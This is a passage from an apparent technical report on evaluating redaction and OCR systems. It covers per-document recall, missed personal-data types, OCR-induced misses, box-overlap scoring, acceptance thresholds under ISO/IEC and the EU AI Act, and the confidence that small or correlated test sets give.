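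Rule-based detection tends to spread its misses across documents. In *Redacting Personal Data* (2026), a set of patterns found 800 of 900 items in 100 documents, a recall of 89%. The patterns found every item of eight types but none of the 100 names of people given as references. If each document had one reference, as the counts suggest, no document was fully covered. With nine items per document, independent misses would have left about 35% of the documents fully covered.

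In *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification*, Dorémus, Russon and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral 7B, a small language model, on emergency department notes from Bordeaux University Hospital. The model reached an F1 of 0.967 over individual items of personal data and fully cleaned 93.3% of the 935 test notes that contained any. Those notes had about 2.05 items each. If misses were independent and recall equaled F1, the model would fully clean 0.967^2.05, or 93.4%, of them, so the misses look roughly independent. At the same rate, a record with 20 items would have only about a 51% chance of being fully cleaned.

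The average number of identifiers can also mislead. In *Development and evaluation of an open source software tool for deidentification*, pathology reports averaged between 0.6 and 3.5 identifiers, depending on their source. The tool did best on the reports with the most identifiers, so a calculation from the two averages would probably have been too pessimistic.

An incompletely redacted record doesn't always identify anyone. In *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks*, the program left part of a name in 13 of the 71 reports that contained one. Experts judged that one of the 13 revealed a direct identifier and two revealed an indirect one. They judged that the other ten, which had leftovers such as initials, would not identify anyone. A tool with very high recall can still make serious misses. In *ClinFly*, a tool removed 443 of 449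 identifiers from medical reports, but three of the six it missed involved a mother's maiden name. In the Bordeaux test, four notes kept a name, and only one of the names was a patient's.

### Recall by type, language and sensitivity

Recall should be read alongside the number of items of each type, because a tool with high recall on a common type can still miss many items. In *De-identification of child protection intake reports using relationship-based replacement (DI-REBAR)*, recall was lowest for hospitals and early learning centres, at 0.61 to 0.62. There were 69 of these, so the tool missed about 27. Recall on names was much higher, at 0.92, but there were 7,464 names, so the tool missed about 600.

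The widest multilingual test is *REDACT*, by Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026). They had a language model write 13,427 records in 25 languages and nine scripts, with 51 types of personal data, and tested five detectors on 1,000 of the records. They also graded the types by sensitivity, placing religion, health, criminal offences and dates of birth in the top grade, and names and account numbers in the middle.

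| Detector | F1 | Recall, most sensitive items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.74 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.57 |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.42 |
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.07 |

In every language, the two large language models did best and Presidio did worst. Presidio's patterns suit numbers, but there is no pattern for a religion or an illness. It also found only 2% of shortened items, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number, while GPT-4.1 found 78% and Claude found 84%.

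These scores make the risk to a real person look greater than it is. *REDACT* also counts the first name and surname in each full name as separate items, so a detector that marks only the full name is scored as missing two items even though it hides the whole name. Recall for masked items has a similar problem, because these include placeholders such as "[NAME]", and missing a placeholder exposes nobody. However, Vats and colleagues warn that generated text may state sensitive facts more plainly than people do, and a plain statement such as "Religion: Catholic" is easier to find than a passing mention of Mass.

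The OpenAI Privacy Filter did best on items with a regular form. Across the 32 benchmarks in 14 languages that Uppala used, its average F1 was 0.78 for email addresses, 0.76 for phone numbers, 0.49 for postal addresses and 0.40 for people's names. In the five datasets for which Uppala gives separate results, F1 for names ranged from 0.39 to 0.80, with a mean of 0.57. The 0.40 average probably includes general NER tests, on which the filter did worse.

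One of those is MultiCoNER 2, the lowercased Wikipedia sentences used in the misspelling tests. The filter's F1 on people's names was 0.40 in English, 0.27 in Hindi, 0.04 in Farsi and 0.03 in Ukrainian. Its label is "private person", so it may be designed to ignore the public figures common in Wikipedia. But that can't explain why it did so much worse in Ukrainian than in English, and a company with Ukrainian customers would need to test the filter on its own records.

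Any recall figure also depends on what the annotators thought should be hidden. A phone number may be harmless in a public directory and sensitive in a medical file. For *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to redact documents. The participants agreed with the benchmark on 89.4% of the items it labels as always requiring redaction, but on only 47.7% of those that depend on context.

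### From the scan to the detector

An OCR error in a scanned document can hide a name from the detector even though a person can still read it on the page. In *AnonLFI 2.0*, Kapelinski, Lautert and colleagues (2025) ran a security report containing a screenshot through Tesseract and a detector. The system missed 8 of 21 items, five because Tesseract misread a low-contrast server name and three because the detector failed. This was a single document, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

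Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, report a much larger test. RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, which researchers use to test document classifiers. Human annotators found personal data on 15,956 of the pages, including 2,342 Social Security numbers. Larson and Leach ran four detectors on 1,773 annotated pages, giving all of them the text from the same OCR program, Amazon Textract. They measured recall by page:

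| Detector | Recall, Social Security numbers |
| --- | --- |
| Presidio | 0.97 |
| Google DLP | 0.93 |
| Amazon Comprehend | 0.77 |
| Microsoft Azure | 0.70 |

Because the text was the same, the gap of 27 points comes from the detectors. Presidio's result also suggests that OCR made few of these numbers unrecognisable. Larson and Leach attribute the misses to how detectors use context. Some look for a word such as "SSN" close to a nine-digit number. They fail when the label is a column heading, which can be many words away from the number in plain OCR text, or when there is no label, as in a biography that gives the number in brackets after a name.

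Singh and Narayanan (2025), in *Unmasking the Reality of PII Masking Models*, also found that labels help detection. They compared texts with a label ("Zip Code 209011") and without one ("209011"). In their simplest texts, Presidio found no personal data in 3% of those with a label and 12% of those without. For another detector, Piiranha, the shares were 22% and 39%. The texts also contained other personal data, so a detector could find something and still miss the postcode.

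For RVL-CDIP, unsupported types of personal data were a bigger problem than missed numbers. The annotators had marked eleven types, and seven of them, including place of birth and home phone number, were not supported by any of the four detectors. The address detectors could not distinguish a home address from an office address. The annotators therefore marked the pages by hand, and software replaced most items with invented ones of the same type. This gives some protection to items they overlooked, since a reader can't tell whether a remaining number is real.

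After finding the text, the program must also cover the right area of the image. In *LeakageBench*, Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov (2026) tested 14 systems on 500 pages of business documents, with an average of 8.6 names, contact details and reference numbers per page. Even the best systems left at least one of these unprotected on 96.8% of the pages that had any.

That figure depends on a strict rule. A box counts only if it has the right type and its overlap with the true box is at least 75% of the total area the two cover. Suppose a name measures 100 by 20 pixels and the program's box extends five pixels past it on every side. The overlap is 2,000 of the 3,300 pixels covered, or 61%, so the name counts as a leak even though it is completely hidden. When the researchers lowered the requirement to 50%, the share of pages with a leak fell from 96.8% to 77.5% for GPT-5.5 with a zoom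 tool.

Even when the type was ignored, 2,549 of the 4,315 items counted as leaks for that system. Nearly 99% of these had a box that overlapped the item but didn't fit well enough, and only about 23 had no box touching them. Some of the ill-fitting boxes would hide the text and others would leave part of it readable, but the published results don't separate the two. For the systems that relied on OCR, recognition errors were a clearer cause. Textract failed to recover 14.6% of the items and Tesseract 17.9%, and no text detector can find a name that OCR has left out.

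## How acceptance thresholds are set and what they can show

An acceptance threshold is the score or pass rate a system must reach before it is deployed. Testers set thresholds in several ways, and most who publish one give no reason for the number.

### Five kinds of threshold

The simplest threshold is a fixed pass rate, such as the 70% in one LangTest walkthrough. OCR tests can use a fixed error rate in the same way. GlotOCR Bench accepts a sentence if its character error rate is at most 5%. Whether a system meets either kind of threshold depends on how hard the test is. In the reading-comprehension test by Zhao and colleagues, a minimum score of 70 would accept Gemma-3-4B at a typo rate of 10% and reject it at 40%, so the threshold means little unless the tester also fixes the severity.

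Other testers set a limit on how far the score may drop from the clean score. Under ISO/IEC (2025), a draft international standard for testing neural networks, a system counts as robust if its performance drops by less than a limit set before the test. As with retention in OCR-Robust, a weak system can pass this test. With a limit of five points, a tagger whose F1 falls from 60 to 56 passes, while one whose F1 falls from 95 to 89 fails.

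Robust Intelligence's *Named Entity Recognition Tests* describes a testing tool that checks F1, precision and recall against both an absolute minimum and a maximum allowed drop from one dataset to another. By default, recall on each entity type must also be within 0.05 of overall recall. The documentation gives no reason for choosing 0.05.

A no-regression rule compares a new version with the previous one. The ISO/IEC draft comes close to such a rule. It requires anyone who re-evaluates a system to repeat the original validation, and it requires systems that keep learning in use to be tested on both the old and the new data. But the draft's regular checks during use apply the original thresholds, so if the minimum is 85%, a system that drops from 95% to 86% still passes.

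A strict rule would reject a new version for any fall in accuracy, including a fall due to chance. Suppose the old version reads 90 of 100 invoice lines correctly and the new one reads 88, because it misreads seven lines that the old one got right and correctly reads five that the old one got wrong. If the versions are equally good, each of these 12 changes is as likely to be a gain as a loss, and seven or more will be losses 39% of the time. Ten or more losses out of 12 would be much better evidence that the new version is worse, because that would happen by chance only 2% of the time.

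The remaining kind starts from the cost of an error. The ISO/IEC draft requires testers to consider the task and its context, but neither it nor Robust Intelligence calculates a limit from costs. The calculation can be short:

highest acceptable error rate = cost of checking one item / cost of one missed error

Suppose checking an invoice costs 0.50 euros, the clerk catches every error, and a wrong payment costs an average of 100 euros to correct. Checking every invoice pays for itself once the error rate exceeds 0.5%. If checking a medical record costs 2 euros and exposing a patient's information costs 20,000, checking every record pays for itself above an error rate of 0.01%. These costs are guesses, especially the one for harm to a patient, but readers can dispute them more easily than an unexplained threshold of 70%.

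### Accuracy bands in library digitisation

Libraries began using OCR on historic newspapers in the early 1990s, so they have long experience with accuracy targets. Holley (2009), in *How Good Can It Get?*, describes how the National Library of Australia looked for an acceptable level. Other libraries and OCR contractors generally agreed on these bands for old newspapers:

| Quality | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
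| Good | 98% to 99% |
| Average | 90% to 98% |
| Poor | below 90% |

They did not agree on whether the percentages referred to characters or words, or to pages or articles. The library concluded that it could not set a minimum until people agreed on how to measure accuracy.

A page's accuracy score can depend heavily on whether characters or words are counted. In *Measuring Mass Text Digitization Quality and Usefulness*, Tanner, Muñoz and Ros (2009) describe a page of 1,000 words and 5,000 characters, with 90% of the characters correct. The 500 wrong characters could be confined to 100 words or spread across 500, so word accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. Tanner and colleagues argue for measuring words, particularly those that matter to people searching the collection.

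Contractors also tended to quote confidence as if it were accuracy. An OCR program assigns each character a confidence score, but only a person can establish whether the character is right. Holley's own figures, which ranged from 71% to 98.02% across a sample of 45 pages printed between 1803 and 1954, were also confidence scores. One contractor suggested checking a sample by hand and using the results to convert confidence into an estimated accuracy for every article. Holley liked the idea but knew of nobody who was using it.

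A fixed accuracy requirement in a contract would also have to allow for the condition of the originals. Holley cites the Dutch national library's survey of about a dozen contractors. One project got 99.8% of words right on 700,000 newspaper pages after manual correction, and another got 68% of characters right on 350,000 pages without it. The library concluded that such rates usually reflect the originals more than the software. A contractor bound to 98% accuracy might have to correct the text by hand or turn down the worst pages.

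Retyping makes a strict contract more realistic. *Quantifying the impact of dirty OCR on historical text analysis* (Hill and Hengchen, 2019) describes a project in which outside companies typed out 2,231 eighteenth-century works. Editors in Oxford and Michigan proofread 5% of each work or five pages, whichever was more, and sent back any work below their standard. Because they judged each work separately, good works could not make up for a bad one. Even so, if ten pages of a 100-page book are bad, a random sample of five pages will miss all ten 58% of the time.

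OCR-D's specification defines measures but sets no pass mark. It is meant to help users choose the best OCR process for their material. OCR-D reports character error rate (CER) for each page because one figure for a whole document would obscure the difference between simple and complex pages.

### The range from 70% to 80%

Hill and Hengchen measured how accurate OCR has to be for particular kinds of research. They compared OCR text of about 337,000 pages with retyped versions of the same pages. For each page, they used the number of words the two versions shared to calculate an F1 score, which averaged 77.4%.

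They then ran several analyses on both versions. One listed pairs of words that occur together unusually often, such as "public nuisance". Another identified the author of a text from the frequency of words and letter groups. They kept only the authorship tests that had succeeded on the retyped text.

| Page quality (word F1) | Mismatched word pairs | Author identified from 1,000 words | Author identified from 10,000 words |
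| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65% to 70% | 46.5% | 72.5% | 74.2% |
| 70% to 75% | 40.2% | 76.0% | 91.0% |
| 75% to 80% | 35.4% | 86.9% | 97.6% |
| 80% to 85% | 28.8% | 93.7% | 96.1% |
| 85% to 90% | 18.9% | 90.1% | 97.1% |
| Above 90% | 10.0% up to 95%, then 3.6% | 90.9% | 97.7% |

Hill and Hengchen conclude that OCR quality below 70% to 75% seriously harms several methods. Van Strien, Beelen and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Impact of OCR Quality on Downstream NLP Tasks*, summarise the results as showing a critical threshold between 70% and 80%, with mostly poor results below it and good ones above.

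That summary fits authorship better than word pairs, for which results keep improving across the whole range of page quality. Even for authorship, the threshold depends on the amount of text. With 10,000 words, pages of 70% to 75% quality give the same success rate as the cleanest pages with 1,000 words. *Effect of data quality on the automated identification of register features*, a later study of the same collection, also reports that most of the linguistic features it examined become harder to identify as quality falls.

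Good average quality also hid a group of words that stayed unreliable. The OCR program had trouble with the long s, so "west" often became "weft". When Hill and Hengchen searched for words used in similar ways to "north", they found "south" even in the text of about 60% quality. For "west", no other compass direction appeared until 85%, and the match was the misreading "thesouth". A historian studying "princess" would have had similar trouble with text that cleared the 80% mark. (These results describe the old OCR text. Houghton (2023), in *Quantifying the Impact of the ECCO Remediation Project*, reports that Gale, the publisher, released improved text in May 2023.)

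van Strien and colleagues ran their own tests on 30,509 Australian newspaper articles with human corrections. For topic modelling, which groups articles by subject, they recommend text quality above 90%, or at least above 80%. In NER, the average F1 for people fell from 0.87 on text with over 90% quality to 0.63 on text with 70% or less. For countries, cities and other political units, it fell from 0.76 to 0.54.

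The real NER losses were probably larger. The researchers treated the tagger's output on the corrected text as the right answer and scored only words they could match between the two versions. They could match 78% of the words in the best group and 30% in the worst, where many garbled names must have dropped out of the test.

The two studies' percentages also use different scales. Hill and Hengchen counted words, while van Strien and colleagues measured character similarity. If errors fall at random on five-letter words, a text with 80% of its characters right has only 33% of its words right. Getting 80% of the words right would take about 96% of the characters. Real errors cluster, which narrows the gap, but someone who confuses the two scales could accept much worse text than intended. Neither study supports using 80% for invoices, where a single wrong digit matters.

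### Standards and the EU AI Act

The ISO/IEC 24029 series, from two international standards bodies, covers the robustness of neural networks. ISO/IEC (2021) is an overview of existing methods. ISO/IEC (2023) covers formal methods, which prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in a defined set. The 2025 draft adds statistical methods. ISO/IEC lists it as under development, with voting closed.

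The draft requires developers to specify which perturbations they expect and how strong these will be. They must also set thresholds before testing and justify them in writing, but the draft does not prescribe any numbers. For tests like those in CheckList, the threshold is the maximum share of cases that may fail. Developers must judge each part of the system's intended use against its own threshold, and they must test meaningful combinations of perturbations as well as single ones.

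Two of the draft's provisions allow weak thresholds. Developers who start without a threshold can set one later based on the system's baseline performance, so the threshold may reflect what the system can do more than what its users need. A system also passes if its measured failure rate is below the limit, whether the test had 20 cases or 20,000. The draft mentions confidence intervals, but for a method that retrains the model on resampled data. Those intervals show how much the results depend on the training data, but not how far a small test can be trusted.

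The EU's AI Act doesn't set a numerical threshold either. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk AI systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and their instructions for use must declare their accuracy levels and the metrics used. A newspaper index is unlikely to count as high-risk, but a program that extracts facts from job applications to help rank candidates could be part of a high-risk system.

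Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says the postponement gives the standards committee time to publish standards on how to comply. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, does not change the wording of Article 15, but it allows the Commission to limit the article's requirements for certain products if other EU law already protects people equally well.

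Guidelines and standards are due to add more detail. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the Commission must also write guidelines on applying Article 15. On its project page *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German standards body DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start of work on a European robustness standard. It gives the same date for an accuracy standard. According to StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, the framework should let companies with high-risk systems obtain a presumption that they comply with the law. The framework has to cover all kinds of AI, so it will probably not set a limit as specific as a maximum CER for invoices.

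### What 20 cases can show

If a system passes 15 of 20 cases, its pass rate is 75%, but a different 20 cases could easily have given another result. A 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain the figure is. The method produces a range that contains the true pass rate in about 95% of repeated tests. A common version, the Wilson interval, has these limits:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

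Here p is the share of cases passed, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Cases passed | Pass rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 of 20 | 75% | 53% to 89% |
| 150 of 200 | 75% | 69% to 80% |
| 1,500 of 2,000 | 75% | 73% to 77% |

All three results clear a minimum of 70%, but only the last gives good evidence that the true pass rate does too. With 20 cases, a system with a true pass rate of 60% has a 25% chance of scoring at least 70%.

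A system that passes every test case may still fail on other inputs. If it fails on 1% of all inputs, the chance that it passes 300 independent cases is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. So a system that passes all 300 could still have a failure rate of about 1%, or 1,000 wrong invoices out of 100,000. In general, after a test without failures, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about three divided by the number of cases.

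Strict limits therefore require large test sets. The company that can accept errors on 0.5% of its invoices needs to test about 600 invoices without an error, or about 950 if it allows one. The hospital with a limit of 0.01% would need about 30,000 records without a miss, all labelled by people. In practice, the hospital could not show that a program meets the limit and would need other safeguards, such as having a person check each record before release.

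### Many variants of one sentence

These calculations assume that the cases are independent. A program can turn ten sentences into 300 cases by making 30 typo variants of each, but a model that handles one variant will often handle the other 29. If all variants of a sentence pass or fail together, the test has only ten independent cases, and passing them all is consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

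Usually the variants are only partly alike. A standard approximation for the number of independent cases is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of variants per sentence and r is the correlation between their results. With 30 variants and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 cases are worth about 19. At the same correlation, the 560 difficult examples in the personal-data test by Zafar and Nowaczyk, ten from each template, would be worth about 100.

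A tester who has several variants of each of ten sentences can estimate the uncertainty in the pass rate by resampling whole sentences. A program draws ten sentences at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, keeps all their variants, and recalculates the pass rate. It does this a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results forms an interval, although ten sentences are too few for a reliable one. It is better to start with 300 different sentences and make one variant of each.

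### A failed group behind a good total

Even a large test can hide a complete failure. Suppose a system passes 94% of 950 cases in Latin script, which is 893, and fails all 50 cases in Georgian script. Its overall pass rate is 89.3%, well above a minimum of 85%. The largest share of the test that can fail completely without the system missing the minimum is

1 − minimum / pass rate on the other cases = 1 − 0.85/0.94 = 9.6%

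The system could therefore fail on 95 Georgian cases out of 1,000 and still be accepted. Adding more cases in the same proportions would make the overall figure more precise but would not fix this problem.

The obvious remedy is to set a minimum for each group, which the ISO/IEC draft also requires in general terms. However, each added group is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a system has a true pass rate of 90% in each of 20 groups, and each group is tested on 50 independent cases with a minimum of 85%. Each group then has a 12% chance of missing the minimum through bad luck, and the chance that at least one group misses it is 93%.

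The table compares this rule with three others. The last column shows how likely each rule is to detect the problem if one group's true pass rate is 80%.

| Rule | Total cases | Rejects a system with 90% in every group | Detects a group with 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall pass rate of at least 85% | 1,000 | almost never | almost never |
| At least 85% in every group of 50 | 1,000 | 93% | 81% |
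| At least 85% in every group of 500 | 10,000 | under 1% | over 99% |
| Reject only if a group's whole interval is below 85%, groups of 50 | 1,000 | 2% | 19% |

With 1,000 cases, the tester has to accept either many false alarms or many missed problems. Avoiding both takes about 10,000 cases. The choice should depend on which mistake would do more harm. A library might reject a system only on clear evidence that it fails on a script. A hospital might accept a system only if each group's whole interval is above 85%, which takes at least 48 passes out of 50. Using fewer, larger groups would also help, as long as the tester doesn't merge a script that fails with one that works.

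A worst-group rule judges a system by its lowest group score. If the rule sets a fixed minimum, every group must meet it. When testers use the rule to rank systems, chance makes the worst score look too low, as with worst-case retention in OCR-Robust. For the system with a true rate of 90% in every group, the lowest of the 20 groups will typically score around 82%. A system tested on more or smaller groups will tend to look worse, so a fair comparison uses the same groups and cases for every system.

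Robust Intelligence's limit of 0.05 applies to the difference between the score for each entity type and the overall score. A tagger with a recall of 0.60 on every type passes, while one with 0.95 overall and 0.89 on places fails, so the rule also needs an absolute minimum. The documentation is unclear about whether only types that score below average should fail. It describes a test for types that do significantly worse than average, but in its example, a subset with a recall of 0.2 triggers a warning when the overall recall is 0.1.

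Setting a minimum for each group works only for groups that someone has thought of. A tester who grouped the eighteenth-century pages by decade or subject would have missed the words with a long s. Reading a random sample of the failures can reveal a missed group, which the tester can then add to the next test.

Some errors are serious enough to justify a list of cases the system must always pass, such as an invoice on which an earlier version misread 1,850 as 1,350. Such a list can be short, and it immediately catches the return of a known error. But even if 50 cases were a random sample, passing all of them would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 6% on similar cases, and a list of past errors is not a random sample. Developers can also fix the listed cases one by one without improving the system elsewhere.

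Long lists also cause false alarms. A system that handles each case correctly 99.9% of the time will fail at least one of 300 cases, and so be rejected, in 26% of runs. This can happen with language models that choose their words partly at random. Running a failed case again would reduce the false alarms, but it would also pass a system that misreads the amount once in a thousand times.
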